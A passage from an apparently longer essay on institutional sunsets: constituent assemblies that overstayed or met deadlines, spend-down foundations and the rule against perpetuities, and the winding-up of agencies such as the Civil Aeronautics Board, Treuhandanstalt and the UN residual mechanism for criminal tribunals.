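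The evidence on institutional interest is mixed. In the 1990s, Eastern European parliaments mostly created weak presidents, as Elster's theory predicts, but most also created strong constitutional courts, which the theory does not predict. The political scientist Gabriel Negretto found that in Latin America's presidential systems, whether the drafters were also legislators made no difference to the balance of power.

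Even if Negretto is right, there is another reason to separate drafting from governing. Members of an assembly that does both keep their power for as long as the drafting lasts, so they have less reason to finish than members of an assembly that only drafts, who gain little from delay except their salaries and some prominence.

### Ten assemblies, and why they are not a sample

No published study appears to show how often constituent assemblies meet their deadlines. In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount found start and end dates for 148 of 150 randomly sampled constitutions written since 1789. The process took 16 months on average, with a median of ten, but they did not compare these times with any deadline. Widner's *Constitution Writing in Post-Conflict Settings* uses a dataset of 195 cases from 1975 to 2002, mainly to study violence and the protection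 of rights.

The nearest thing to a count is the *Database on Constitution-Building Processes in Fragile Settings* from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. The database records whether the drafters had a time limit, whether they kept to it, and whether they could stand in the next election. However, it covers only conflict-affected countries since 2001, and only attempts that ended with a new, amended or restored constitution, so it leaves out countries where the drafters ran out of time and nobody tried again.

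The assemblies in the table below are famous, often because they ended badly, so they cannot supply a base rate.

| Assembly | Term set | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's Long Parliament, 1640–1660 | None; the king could dissolve it | 19 years, with interruptions | Made permanent in 1641; dissolved itself in 1660 |
| The Rump, what remained of it after a purge, 1648–1653 | Until November 1654, by its own vote | 4 years 4 months | Cut short |
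| French Constituent Assembly, 1789–1791 | Until it finished a constitution | 2 years 3 months | Ended |
| French Convention, 1792–1795 | None | 3 years 1 month | Carried over |
| Russia, January 1918 | None | About 13 hours | Cut short |
| Pakistan, 1947–1954 | None | 7 years 2 months | Cut short |
| Colombia, 1991 | 5 months | 5 months | Ended |
| Nepal, 2008–2012 | 2 years | 4 years | Renewed four times, then ended |
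| Venezuela, 2017–2020 | 2 years, by its own vote | 3 years 5 months | Renewed once, then ended |
| Chile, 2021–2022 | 9 months, plus 3 if needed | 12 months | Ended |

### Assemblies that prolonged their power

The Long Parliament met as an ordinary parliament but went on to abolish the monarchy. In 1641 it needed loans to pay two armies, and lenders were wary of a parliament that Charles I could dissolve at any moment. That May he approved an act under which only another act of Parliament could dissolve it. The act made Parliament a more credible borrower but removed the only lawful way for anyone else to end it. The army expelled the members in 1653 and again in 1659, and both times they later returned and claimed to still be the lawful parliament. They voted to dissolve it in March 1660.

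France's Convention met in 1792 to write a republican constitution, completed one in 1793 and then suspended it because of the war. When it finished another in 1795, it decreed that its own members had to fill two thirds of the seats, 500 of 750, in the legislature that would replace it. Most members feared that royalists would win a free election. Pierre Baudin, who presented the plan, also argued that the Constituent Assembly's departure in 1791 had shown how easily an entirely new legislature could bring down an untried constitution.

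French voters approved the constitution of 1795 by more than a million votes to about 50,000, but the two-thirds decree, which reserved two-thirds of the new legislature's seats for members of the Convention, passed by only about 205,000 to 108,000. Troops under Napoleon Bonaparte put down an armed rising against the decree in Paris. Voters then elected fewer than 500 of the old members, so those who had won seats chose the rest from their former colleagues. The arrangement was temporary, since a third of the seats came up for election each year. But when voters rejected nearly all the retiring members in 1797 and royalists made large gains, the government used the army to annul the results in about half the country.

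Nepal's assembly, elected after a ten-year civil war, was also the country's parliament. The interim constitution gave it two years and allowed one extension of up to six months, but the assembly could amend that constitution by a two-thirds vote. It did so four times, adding a year, three months, three months and finally six months. The parties bargained over each extension. In May 2010 the Maoists, the largest party, backed the first one only after the prime minister agreed to resign.

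The assembly made little progress on the constitution during the extra time. Simkhada's *Lost Nine Months* reported that it sat only five times in the first nine months of the one-year extension. The chairman of its drafting committee said that the work had not advanced in a year. The parties could not agree on how many provinces Nepal should have or whether to draw them along ethnic lines. The Supreme Court eventually allowed one last extension and then refused another, and the assembly lapsed in May 2012 without a constitution.

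Nepal's court limited the constituent assembly's term, which Sieyès thought no constituted power could do, and the politicians complied. But as Zulueta-Fülscher (2023) explains in *How Constitution-Making Fails and What We Can Learn from It*, the interim constitution did not provide for a second assembly, and the only body able to amend it no longer existed. The parties had to improvise, and put the chief justice in charge of a caretaker government until an election in November 2013. The second assembly also missed deadlines before adopting a constitution in September 2015, five months after a devastating earthquake.

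Drafting a constitution seems never to have been the main purpose of Venezuela's 2017 constituent assembly. President Nicolás Maduro called it after the opposition had won control of the ordinary legislature, and the opposition boycotted the election of its members. The assembly gave itself up to two years, took over the power to legislate within weeks, and in May 2019 extended its term to the end of 2020. It closed on that date without having published a draft. Days later a new legislature controlled by Maduro's party took office, so he no longer needed the assembly.

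These four bodies all made laws or governed while they sat, which fits the case for separation. India's assembly did too, but it used its extra time well. It missed its own deadline by more than two years, partly because of war and partition, but its constitution has been in force since 1950.

### Assemblies that others closed

In November 1651 the Rump Parliament voted to sit no later than 3 November 1654, but Oliver Cromwell brought soldiers into the chamber and expelled its members in April 1653. He accused them of planning to keep their seats and hold elections only for the vacant ones. The bill they were debating disappeared that day, so historians cannot check his accusation against the text, though many now think the bill provided for a general election.

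Russia's constituent assembly sat for less than a day, too briefly to extend its mandate. The Bolsheviks had seized power weeks before the election of November 1917, in which they won about a quarter of the vote. When the assembly met on 18 January 1918, it refused to endorse their government, and the Bolsheviks walked out. Before dawn, the guards said they were tired and told the remaining members to leave. The government then dissolved the assembly by decree.

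Governor-General Ghulam Muhammad dissolved Pakistan's constituent assembly, which was also the legislature, in October 1954, after it had sat for seven years without producing a constitution. He declared that it had lost the people's confidence, which was plausible because the ruling party had just suffered a crushing defeat in the country's most populous province. But the assembly was close to finishing a constitution, and a month earlier it had voted to curb his powers.

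The assembly's president sued, and in 1955 the Federal Court ruled against him. It held that the assembly's constitutional laws had needed the governor-general's assent, although the assembly had long acted as if they did not. The court also held that the governor-general could not write a constitution himself, so he had to convene another assembly. That assembly completed a constitution in 1956.

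Theoretically unlimited authority did little to protect any of these assemblies from people who had troops or police. Delay made them easier to attack, because Cromwell and Ghulam Muhammad could both claim to be ending an overlong mandate. An assembly that finishes on time gives its enemies less of a pretext, although the Bolsheviks dissolved the Russian assembly without the excuse of delay.

### Assemblies that finished and left

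In June 1789 the members of what became France's Constituent Assembly swore not to separate until the country had a constitution. They completed it in September 1791 and left at the end of the month. By then voters had already elected the next legislature, which met the following day. The old members would have found it much harder to stay once their successors were waiting to take over.

Colombia's assembly opened on 5 February 1991 with a deadline of 4 July, and it finished on time. It had already freed itself from other limits, helped by a 1990 Supreme Court ruling that the delegates could change any part of the constitution. It used that freedom to end the sitting Congress's term early and call a new election for October. In the interim, a 36-member commission chosen by the assembly, with delegates filling up to half the seats, could block some presidential decrees. This kept a few delegates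 in power a little longer, but the commission closed when the new Congress met in December.

Chile used the most detailed safeguards. A 2019 constitutional amendment gave its Convention nine months and allowed one three-month extension. *Managing Deadlines*, by CTN, a research network at the University of Melbourne, notes that members could not request the extension until 15 days before the nine months ended, so they had to plan as though they would not get it. Any further time would have required Congress to amend the constitution again. The Convention had no power to legislate and could not change the two-thirds majority it needed to approve its text. It delivered a draft on 4 July 2022, exactly a year after it opened, and dissolved.

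The Convention dissolved by its deadline, but voters rejected its draft that September by 62 per cent to 38. The old constitution stayed in force, so missing the deadline would have had much the same legal result.

### What a bar on later office costs

France, Colombia and Chile all barred assembly members from moving straight into the next legislature, on the theory that people will write fairer rules for an office they cannot hold. Benjamin Franklin had a similar aim in 1787, when he proposed that senators receive no salary so that nobody could accuse the delegates of "having carved out places for ourselves". His motion lost six states to five.

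On 16 May 1791, Maximilien Robespierre proposed barring the members of France's constituent assembly from the legislature that would have to make their constitution work, and the assembly agreed unanimously. Elster suspects that many members supported the bar because they were afraid of looking self-interested. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* calls the result "disastrous", because the radical Jacobin clubs easily dominated the inexperienced newcomers. Within a year of the new legislature's first meeting, France was at war and the monarchy had fallen.

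The bar probably made things worse, but it gets too much of the blame. Many of the newcomers had held local office since 1789. The king's attempt to flee Paris in June 1791 had also destroyed much of the trust that a constitutional monarchy required, and experienced legislators could not have restored it easily.

In Colombia, the bar on delegates running for Congress was part of the deal to end Congress's term early, since it showed that the delegates were not simply trying to take the seats themselves. It mainly hurt newer parties. A party founded by former M-19 guerrillas won more than a quarter of the assembly's elected seats, but less than a tenth of the Senate that October. Other factors contributed, including the older parties' strong local organisations, but a new party has few well-known candidates to replace the ones it cannot run. Unlike the French constitution, Colombia's has lasted.

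Chile's milder bar kept members out of elected office for one year after they left. Even a short bar stops members from designing a seat and taking it at once, and the country loses their experience only briefly.

Widner mentions that barring members from standing for the next legislature creates difficulties. One is that barred members have more reason to prolong the current assembly. In Colombia and Chile, a closing date set by someone else countered this temptation. In an assembly free to choose its own date, a bar could make overstaying more likely.

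### When opponents only have to wait

Elster's argument for a time limit assumes that everyone loses if the assembly fails. Suppose two parties both want a new constitution, but one can tolerate delay better. Without a deadline, the patient party can hold out until the other gives in. A deadline reduces this advantage because holding out could leave both parties with nothing.

If the existing constitution remains in force when the assembly's term ends, a party that prefers it can win by preventing agreement until then, and a shorter term makes this easier. Zulueta-Fülscher warns that some parties delay to make the process collapse, and thinks this may have happened in South Sudan. But a longer term doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a determined minority more time to hold the process hostage.

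Delay seems to have helped the established parties in Nepal, whether or not they planned it. These parties wanted at most six provinces, while the Maoists and the Madhesi, a marginalised group from the southern plains, wanted 10 to 14. No side had the two-thirds majority it needed in the first assembly. The Maoists fell to third place in the 2013 election, and the constitution of 2015 created seven provinces, over strong Madhesi objections.

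The voting rule determines who can use this tactic. In Chile, 52 of the 155 members could block a clause. The main right-wing coalition had only 37 seats, so it could not stall the Convention by itself, and the majority could write a draft without it. Zulueta-Fülscher considers this exclusion a critical reason for the draft's defeat in the referendum, where conservatives could campaign against a text they had barely shaped.

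Another approach is to change what happens if the assembly fails. Zulueta-Fülscher suggests that an unfinished text could take effect as an interim constitution, so that opponents cannot keep the old order just by waiting. Somalia did something like this in 2012, after missing its original deadline by years, though its provisional constitution left key parts of the federal system undecided. South Africa's fallback referendum, described earlier, also left the minority parties with little to gain from delaying.

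## Limiting a body's money through spend-down and the rule against perpetuities

A spend-down foundation plans to give away all its money and close. Its trustees cannot take back money they have already given away, so it faces a stronger limit than an end date alone, which Nepal's constituent assembly could vote to extend. The rule against perpetuities, a legal doctrine, has also long restricted how far into the future private owners can control their property. The best-known spend-down foundations closed as planned, but more than half of US states have repealed the rule or extended the period it allows so far that it has almost no effect.

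### How a falling balance limits a body's life

A foundation with $100 million that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation can last for ever if it spends only its earnings of $5 million a year. If it spends about $8 million a year, it runs out of money in 20 years. In general, a foundation with a starting sum E and a real return r lasts n years if it spends rE/(1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) each year. To last 50 years at the same return, the $100 million foundation would spend about $5.5 million a year, so for years it can look much like a permanent one.

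The next table shows how much trustees could spend each year for ever if they abandoned the 20-year plan at different points.

| Years into the plan | Money left | Permanent yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $5.0 million |
| 5 | $83 million | $4.2 million |
| 10 | $62 million | $3.1 million |
| 15 | $35 million | $1.7 million |
| 19 | $8 million | $0.4 million |

As trustees spend down a foundation's money, they have less and less to save by keeping it open, whereas other bodies tend to have more to lose by closing as they age. After 15 years, the trustees could keep the foundation open only by cutting its budget by almost four fifths.

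A spend-down limit is only as reliable as the forecast of investment returns. Spending $8 million a year would exhaust a $100 million fund in 16 years at a 3 per cent return, in 31 years at 7 per cent, and never at 8 per cent. New income can also remove the limit, so a falling balance does not constrain a public body that can charge fees, borrow or ask a legislature for more money.

### The Rosenwald Fund

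Julius Rosenwald, who ran the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck, set up a fund in 1917 that helped build more than 5,300 schools for black children in the rural South. In 1928 he told the trustees to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. His grandson Peter Ascoli explains Rosenwald's reasons in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*. Rosenwald thought that trustees tended to hoard money, that permanent organisations became bureaucratic, and that later generations could meet their own needs. He liked to cite a fund for travellers stranded in St Louis on their way west by covered wagon. Railways had made the fund useless, but its terms prevented anyone from spending the money on something else.

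The Depression nearly closed the fund much sooner. All its money was in Sears shares, and its assets fell from over $40 million in 1928 to just under $3 million four years later, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rosenwald’s Shadow*. Rosenwald died in January 1932, leaving pledges that the fund could not easily pay. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund* (2007) reports that its managers got $200,000 from a Carnegie endowment and more than $250,000 from a Rockefeller board, which wanted part of that money repaid.

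Edwin Embree, the fund's president, closed it in June 1948, nine years before the deadline. By then it had committed about $22.5 million (JTA, 1948). It transferred some of its last cash to a foundation run by Rosenwald's son so that one of the fund's experts could keep working on race relations.

### The Olin Foundation and Atlantic Philanthropies

The industrialist John M. Olin used his foundation to promote free enterprise and limited government. Henry Ford II had resigned from the Ford Foundation's board, complaining that it showed little interest in the business system that had created its wealth. Olin feared that people who did not share his principles would take over his foundation too, so he told his trustees, most of them business associates a generation younger, to spend everything within their working lives.

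Olin died in 1982 and left his foundation about $50 million. Its director, James Piereson, describes what followed in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*. The foundation could not plan its closure while Olin's widow was alive, because it would inherit whatever remained of her share. When she died in 1993, the foundation had about $40 million left and received another $100 million. The board then agreed to close between 2004 and 2009.

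At a 5 per cent return, spending $20 million a year would have used up that $140 million in about nine years. The foundation lasted twelve, helped by a long stock market boom. Near the end, Piereson moved all the money into bonds to be confident he could pay the grants he had promised. The foundation closed in late 2005, with a few payments due over the next two or three years. Piereson considered leaving that money in a trust with its own small board, but recognised that critics might say this extended the foundation's life.

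The programmes Olin's money helped start have lasted much longer. National Review (2005) lists law-and-economics programmes at five leading law schools and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers that grew out of a 1982 conference. The foundation refused to give these groups endowments, so they had to find other donors.

Atlantic Philanthropies was far larger. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, transferred his family's whole stake in his businesses to it in 1984. He believed donors should give while they are alive, because money can do more good if it is spent on problems before they grow. In 2002 he and the board decided to close the foundation by the end of 2020. It made its last grants in 2016, then spent four years monitoring them and publishing what it had learned. Oechsli reports in *The Atlantic Philanthropies Signs Off* that Feeney signed the dissolution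 papers himself, after the foundation had given away more than $8 billion. The last big commitment, more than $740 million, went to a fellowship programme for future leaders that was meant to continue after the foundation closed.

### The Gates Foundation's new deadline

The Gates Foundation has changed its end date several times, always to an earlier one. Its first charter, in 2000, called for it to close several decades after the deaths of Bill and Melinda Gates. In 2006 they promised to spend everything within 50 years of the deaths of the three trustees, who then included Warren Buffett. A later plan shortened this to 20 years after Bill Gates's death. In May 2025, Gates announced in *My new deadline* that the foundation would close on 31 December 2045, because there were so many urgent problems and he believed the foundation could meet its goals sooner.

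Gates expects the foundation to spend more than $200 billion before it closes, about twice what it gave away in its first 25 years. The NonProfit Times' *Gates Foundation To Sunset, Close in 20 Years* put the foundation's assets at $76.9 billion in 2023 and Gates's own fortune at $108 billion, of which he planned to keep 1 per cent. The foundation's assets and the other 99 per cent of his fortune add up to about $184 billion.

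The foundation's 2026 budget is about $9 billion, just under 5 per cent of its assets and Gates's fortune combined. At a 5 per cent real return, that combined sum would never run out at this rate of spending. The foundation would have to spend almost $15 billion a year to exhaust it in 20 years. But without further gifts from Gates, the foundation's own assets would last only about 11 years at $9 billion a year. For now, the closing date therefore depends much more on what Gates and the board decide than on a falling balance.

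The foundation has started to shrink its staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the board capped operating costs at $1.25 billion a year and approved cutting up to 500 of 2,375 posts by 2030. The aim is to leave more money for grants, but the cuts would also leave fewer employees with a reason to resist closure. Gates will be 90 at the end of 2045, so he may not be able to insist that the foundation close on time.

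### Who makes a foundation keep its promise

| Foundation | Limit | Closed | Donor at closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenwald Fund | 25 years after the donor's death | 1948 | Dead for 16 years |
| John M. Olin Foundation | The trustees' working lives | 2005 | Dead for 23 years |
| Whitaker Foundation | 40 years after the donor's death | 2006 | Dead |
| Atlantic Philanthropies | End of 2020 | 2020 | Alive, and signed the papers |

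Feeney is the only donor here who lived to see his foundation close. The others relied on trustees who agreed with them. Olin picked most of his trustees personally, and Rosenwald hired Embree, who shared his dislike of bureaucracy. The Whitaker Foundation, which funded biomedical engineering research, was even less bound to close, because its donor had only suggested the limit in its founding papers, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

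These foundations are well known because they closed, so they cannot show how often trustees abandon a plan to close. Ascoli considers foundations with a time limit the exception, because most donors want to perpetuate their own name or their family's. In 1969 two members of Congress proposed ending every new foundation 25 years after its donor's death, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

### The case for a permanent endowment

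When Rosenwald published his views in 1929, Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, replied that future generations might be less generous than their predecessors. The Rosenwald Fund's history supports Lowell, since the fund survived the Depression partly because an endowment created by Andrew Carnegie still had money to give.

Permanent foundations can also build expertise. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Operating Principles of the Larger Foundations* argues that foundations are the only donors able to work full time on learning how to give well. Closing one disperses that knowledge. Some of Olin's allies compared its spend-down to suicide, and Piereson himself worried that without new donors, conservatives could quickly lose the ground they had gained.

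A permanent foundation also eventually gives away more. With $100 million and a 5 per cent return, the 20-year plan pays out about $160 million. A permanent foundation that spends only its $5 million annual return passes that total after about 32 years and continues indefinitely. However, the two plans have the same present value at a 5 per cent discount rate. The better choice depends on whether the benefits of a grant grow faster than the investments would have. Eradicating a disease helps every later generation, which favours spending early. But some future problems have not been noticed yet, and donors cannot fund research on them today, which favours keeping money for later.

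Both arguments assume that somebody will spend the money well a century from now. A permanent endowment makes more sense for a university, whose purpose changes slowly, than for a campaign that might achieve its goal or fail. Such an endowment is also much harder to justify for a body with power over other people, because with a permanent income it would not have to ask anyone for money.

### The rule against perpetuities

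English judges developed the rule against perpetuities from the late seventeenth century to stop landowners controlling their estates for generations after their deaths. It applies to future interests, which are rights to property that depend on a later event. Such a right vests when its holder is known and has no conditions left to meet. The right is valid only if it is certain from the start to vest or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the owner created it.

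Suppose Anna dies in 2026 and leaves money in trust for her childless son Ben for life, then for the first of his children to reach 21. The gift is valid because any child of Ben's who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of his death, ignoring a few months for a child born after he dies.

If the age were 25 instead, a child born to Ben in 2030 would reach it in 2055. But Ben and everyone else who was alive when Anna died could die in 2031, and the permitted period would then end in 2052. Under the original rule, this possibility would make the gift to the child void from the start, even if Ben actually lived to 90.

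Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, give two reasons for the rule against perpetuities. It kept property on the market, since land is hard to sell if its eventual owners are unknown, and it limited control by the dead. An owner can judge the needs of relatives he knows and can reasonably plan for the next generation until it grows up. Beyond that, his instructions are likely to be a poor fit for circumstances he could not foresee. The first reason has weakened because most trusts now hold shares and bonds that the trustee can sell.

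The original rule was notorious for absurd results. Courts had to consider whether an 80-year-old might have another child, or whether a married man might leave a widow who was not yet born. From the 1950s, many states softened the rule by letting courts wait to see what happened, and a model law of 1986 allowed 90 years for this. Skilled lawyers could already make a trust last about a century by tying it to the lives of a dozen healthy babies, or in England to the lives of Queen Victoria's descendants.

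The law lets charitable trusts last forever because they benefit the public. A court can usually redirect the money if a charity's purpose becomes impossible, but Rosenwald's example of the covered wagons shows how long that can take.

### How states competed to drop the rule

In 1986 Congress imposed a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but exempted each donor's first $1 million. Money in an exempt trust, including all its later growth, escapes estate and gift taxes for as long as state law lets the trust continue. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach cite an estimate, though they doubt its assumptions, that $1 million growing at 5 per cent a year would become $131.5 million after a century in such a trust, but only $10.4 million if it were taxed every 25 years.

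Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had already abolished the rule, so donors elsewhere could gain from naming a trustee there. Delaware followed in 1995, and its bill cited the three states' "competitive advantage" in attracting trusts. Banks lobbied for repeal in other states, whose legislatures hardly debated the rule's merits. Some states kept only a nominal limit, such as 360 years in Florida and 1,000 years in Utah and Wyoming. The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free* now counts 28 states that allow trusts to last forever or nearly forever.

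Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used banks' reports to federal regulators to compare changes in trust assets in states that abolished the rule with changes in other states. Through 2003, abolition raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20 per cent. This implies that roughly $100 billion, about a tenth of all reported trust assets, had moved to the 17 states that had abolished the rule by then. States that abolished the rule but taxed the income of out-of-state trusts had no noticeable gain. A follow-up paper, *Perpetuities or Taxes* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff 2006), found that abolishing the rule had not brought states extra trust business before the 1986 tax. Donors apparently moved their money more to avoid tax than to control distant descendants.

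The $100 billion estimate has a wide margin of error and leaves out trustees that do not report to federal bank regulators. The business has also grown since then. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, South Dakota now holds about 9 per cent of the country's trust assets.

Even constitutional bans have not stopped states from competing for perpetual trusts. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports that nine state constitutions prohibit perpetuities, but five of those states have passed laws that purport to allow perpetual trusts. A donor needs only one state without the rule to escape it, so the limit is effective only if nearly every state keeps it. Trustees who regret a spend-down plan cannot recover money they have already spent by moving to a state that allows perpetual trusts, such as South Dakota.

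Congress could restore a limit without the states' help by ending the tax exemption after a fixed number of years. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation proposed closing the loophole in 2005. Congress has instead raised the exemption, from $1.5 million that year to $15 million in 2026.

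## Closing a body and dealing with what is left

A foundation that has spent its money has little to hand over when it closes, but a public body usually still has staff, records, debts and duties that someone has to keep performing. Any of these can become a reason to postpone the closing date, and who takes them over determines whether the body's power has actually ended.

### The tasks of the last years

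A body that plans to close has to stop taking new work well before its closing date. Atlantic Philanthropies made its last grants four years before it dissolved. If a court accepts cases until its final week, it will close with a backlog, and people with pending cases will want it to stay open.

Next, someone has to list every duty that must continue and find another body to perform each one. The usual problem is that the drafters forget a duty. The old body then loses its authority to perform that duty on the closing date, even if no other body has gained it. Transferring the whole list to one successor is also a problem, because it only renames the old body.

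Staff with good prospects tend to leave before a body closes. The presidents of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia complained for years that they were losing experienced people in the middle of trials. To keep staff, an employer can offer a bonus for staying to the end or a guaranteed job afterwards. The guaranteed job also weakens staff's motive to fight the closure, though it makes the successor body larger.

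Assets, archives and liabilities often take the longest to deal with. Buyers who know that a seller has a deadline can wait for a lower price. Lawsuits and debts can last for decades, so someone with money has to take them over. Someone also has to take ownership of any surplus, as the members of the coal and steel treaty found.

The legislature also has to repeal the body's powers, or a later government can give them to someone else. Only the powers needed to wind it up, such as selling property or defending lawsuits, have to last until the end. Congress removed the main powers of the US airline regulator years before it closed the agency.

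### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Neither the Board nor its predecessor had approved a new major airline since 1938. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the Board's control of domestic routes at the end of 1981 and of domestic fares a year later. The Board closed on 31 December 1984, so it spent its last two years without the powers that mattered most to airlines.

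Its own leaders had argued for this. A 1975 study by the Board's staff recommended ending most control of routes and fares within three to five years, and in 1976 its chairman, John Robson, told Congress that the Board favoured deregulation. President Carter then replaced him with Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written a leading work on regulation. The evidence was unusually clear, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the Board's control, charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines on routes of similar length.

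Kahn and his colleagues also had little to lose personally, since most had careers outside the Board. Kahn left for a White House post soon after Carter signed the act. By then the Board was protecting established airlines much less, because it had freely approved discount fares and new routes. United, the largest airline, supported deregulation because the Board had long prevented it from expanding.

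Moving the remaining duties was harder. In 1980 GAO, Congress's audit office, described a plan for five task forces to match each duty with an agency and work out how many staff the duty needed. Foreign air services and subsidies for small communities would go to the Department of Transportation, and oversight of mergers to the Department of Justice. The Board would transfer the staff who did this work and abolish everything else.

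The plan did not make clear who would take over consumer protection, including compensation for passengers turned away from overbooked flights. Nine months before the closing date, GAO's *The Future of the Civil Aeronautics Board's Consumer Protection Functions* (1984) warned that the 1978 act neither kept these rules nor transferred them. Since 1981, Congress had been considering a bill to settle the transfers. The final version, the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984*, became law 88 days before the Board closed.

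The 1984 act gave the Department of Transportation responsibility for consumer protection and, until the end of 1988, control of airline mergers. In 1986 the department approved two large mergers over the objections of the Department of Justice, which would have decided them under the original plan. The Federal Aviation Administration also had unfinished work. In the first week of January 1985, it had to extend an interim rule it had written in 1978 partly to prepare for the Board's closure (FAA, *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 38*, 1985).

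No agency regained control of domestic fares and routes, so that power counts as "ended". The other duties carried over. The subsidies for small communities had their own ten-year limit, but Congress extended them in 1987 and made them permanent in 1996.

### The Resolution Trust Corporation

Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to sell the assets of failed savings banks. It was due to close on 31 December 1996, but in December 1993 Congress changed the date to 31 December 1995. The same law released the last $18.3 billion for the cleanup, after Congress had withheld new money for more than a year and a half. The earlier closing date was probably one of the concessions made to get the funding passed.

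The corporation's workload could shrink to almost nothing. According to *Resolution Trust Corporation* (Lawson 2020), it dealt with 747 thrifts whose assets had a book value of $455 billion, and had $7.7 billion of assets left when it closed, less than 2 per cent of the total. It stopped taking on newly failed thrifts in mid-1995, when responsibility for them passed to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

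The corporation's permanent employees had certain rights to jobs at the FDIC, whether they left before or on the closing date. GAO told Congress that about 900 had moved by June 1995. Moving people early gave the FDIC time to absorb them but left fewer people to finish the corporation's work.

GAO's *Cleanup of the Thrift Industry* repeated a warning that the work would not be complete by the corporation's closing date, and that its final cost would depend partly on how well the FDIC used the people and methods it inherited. Six months before the closure, GAO still saw unresolved questions about money, staffing, plans for selling particular assets and how to merge the two bodies' inspectors general. The corporation still closed on time, and the FDIC took over its assets, liabilities and financial records and prepared its last accounts. The fund that received the assets was still in the FDIC's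 books almost thirty years later.

This closure was orderly, but it counts as "carried over" because the FDIC gained the power to deal with failed thrifts. Nobody had wanted that power to disappear, since some thrifts would always fail.

### The Treuhandanstalt

Germany's Treuhandanstalt had a similar task on a much larger scale. In 1990 it took charge of East Germany's state-owned firms, which had about 4.08 million employees, almost half the region's workforce. By the end of 1994, only about 66,000 people still worked for the agency or its firms. *Auflösung der Treuhandanstalt*, on the archive site German History in Documents and Images, reports more than 15,000 sales of firms and parts of firms.

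The agency shut regional offices as they finished their work. The branch in Halle closed in September 1992, after privatizing 575 of about 1,000 small and medium-sized local firms, according to German History in Documents and Images. Only 70,000 of the 200,000 jobs there remained.

The agency's quick sales left problems for later. Buyers promised to invest DM 211 billion and provide 1.5 million jobs, but the early contracts had no penalties for breaking these promises. Birgit Breuel, the agency's president, estimated in 1992 that 20 to 30 per cent of the promised jobs never appeared. Sales raised about DM 67 billion, and the agency finished with a deficit of DM 256 billion.

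On 30 December 1994 Breuel unscrewed the agency's nameplate. Two days later the same legal body continued under a new name, the Federal Agency for Unification-Related Special Tasks, and many of its employees kept their jobs. It mainly checked whether buyers were honouring their contracts, while separate companies managed farmland and other property. The renamed agency largely stopped operating at the end of 2000, but the farmland company was still in business three decades after the nameplate was removed.

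The outcome is therefore "carried over", although the agency had nearly finished selling firms. Closing it later might have produced better contracts, but it would have kept thousands of firms in state ownership longer, with taxpayers covering their losses.

### The Yugoslavia tribunal and its residual mechanism

The UN Security Council created the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and later asked it to finish by 2010. Prosecutors issued their last war-crimes indictments in early 2005, but the tribunal could not try suspects who were still at large. Police in Serbia did not arrest Ratko Mladić, the wartime commander of the Bosnian Serb army, until 2011. The tribunal convicted him in November 2017 and closed at the end of that year, seven years after its target date.

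By then the Council had created the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT) to take over from this tribunal and a similar one for Rwanda. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) quotes the founding resolution of 2010, which called for a "small, temporary and efficient structure". The Mechanism has branches in The Hague and in Arusha, Tanzania. It keeps the archives and helps national prosecutors. It also supervises the sentences of 40 prisoners and the protection of about 3,200 victims and witnesses, according to IRMCT's *President Gatti Santana briefs the UN Security Council*.

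The Yugoslavia tribunal cost about $170 million a year at its peak in 2008 and 2009. The Mechanism's budget, which covers the work left by both tribunals, fell from about $97 million in 2020 to about $65 million in 2024. Its last major trial, of Félicien Kabuga, a Rwandan businessman charged with genocide, ended without a verdict. Judges had suspended the case because of his health, and he died in May 2026.

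The UN's internal auditors concluded in February 2026 that the Mechanism's structure was "no longer fit for purpose". They warned that without a plan for finishing, it could operate longer than was justified. The secretary-general had already set out options for moving the archives and some of the help for prosecutors to the UN Secretariat, and the Mechanism's president, Graciela Gatti Santana, supported this. Governments still had not decided where the tribunal's archives should go eight years after it closed.

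The Mechanism is hard to close because it continues by default. After an initial four years, it runs for successive two-year periods unless the Security Council decides otherwise. Russia, with some support from China, wants a firm closing date, but the United States, Britain or France could veto a resolution that set one. Russia can influence the chief prosecutor's appointment, which needs the Council's approval. The prosecutor's term ran out on 30 June 2026 without an agreement.

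Three days later Russia's foreign ministry declared that the Mechanism had ceased to exist because the Council had not renewed it, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. The founding resolution does not support this claim, since the Mechanism continues if the Council does nothing. The ministry also criticised Gatti Santana's refusal to release Mladić, who was seriously ill. The talks were still deadlocked in late July, according to *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?* (Latif, 2026), an article in a Bosnian newspaper. Most Council members feared that setting a closing date would endanger witnesses and the enforcement of sentences.

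### The UN force in Lebanon

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), a peacekeeping force in the south of the country, had the opposite default and would end unless the Security Council renewed its mandate. The Council created it in March 1978, after an Israeli invasion, with a six-month mandate that it kept renewing for more than 47 years. Each renewal needed a new resolution, so any permanent member could end the force by vetoing a renewal.

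The United States used this leverage in 2025. Under pressure from Washington and Israel, the Council unanimously extended the force's mandate for the last time, to 31 December 2026, and gave it up to a year to withdraw. The 7,500 remaining peacekeepers are due to start leaving on 1 January 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Lebanon faces security vacuum as UNIFIL withdrawal looms*.

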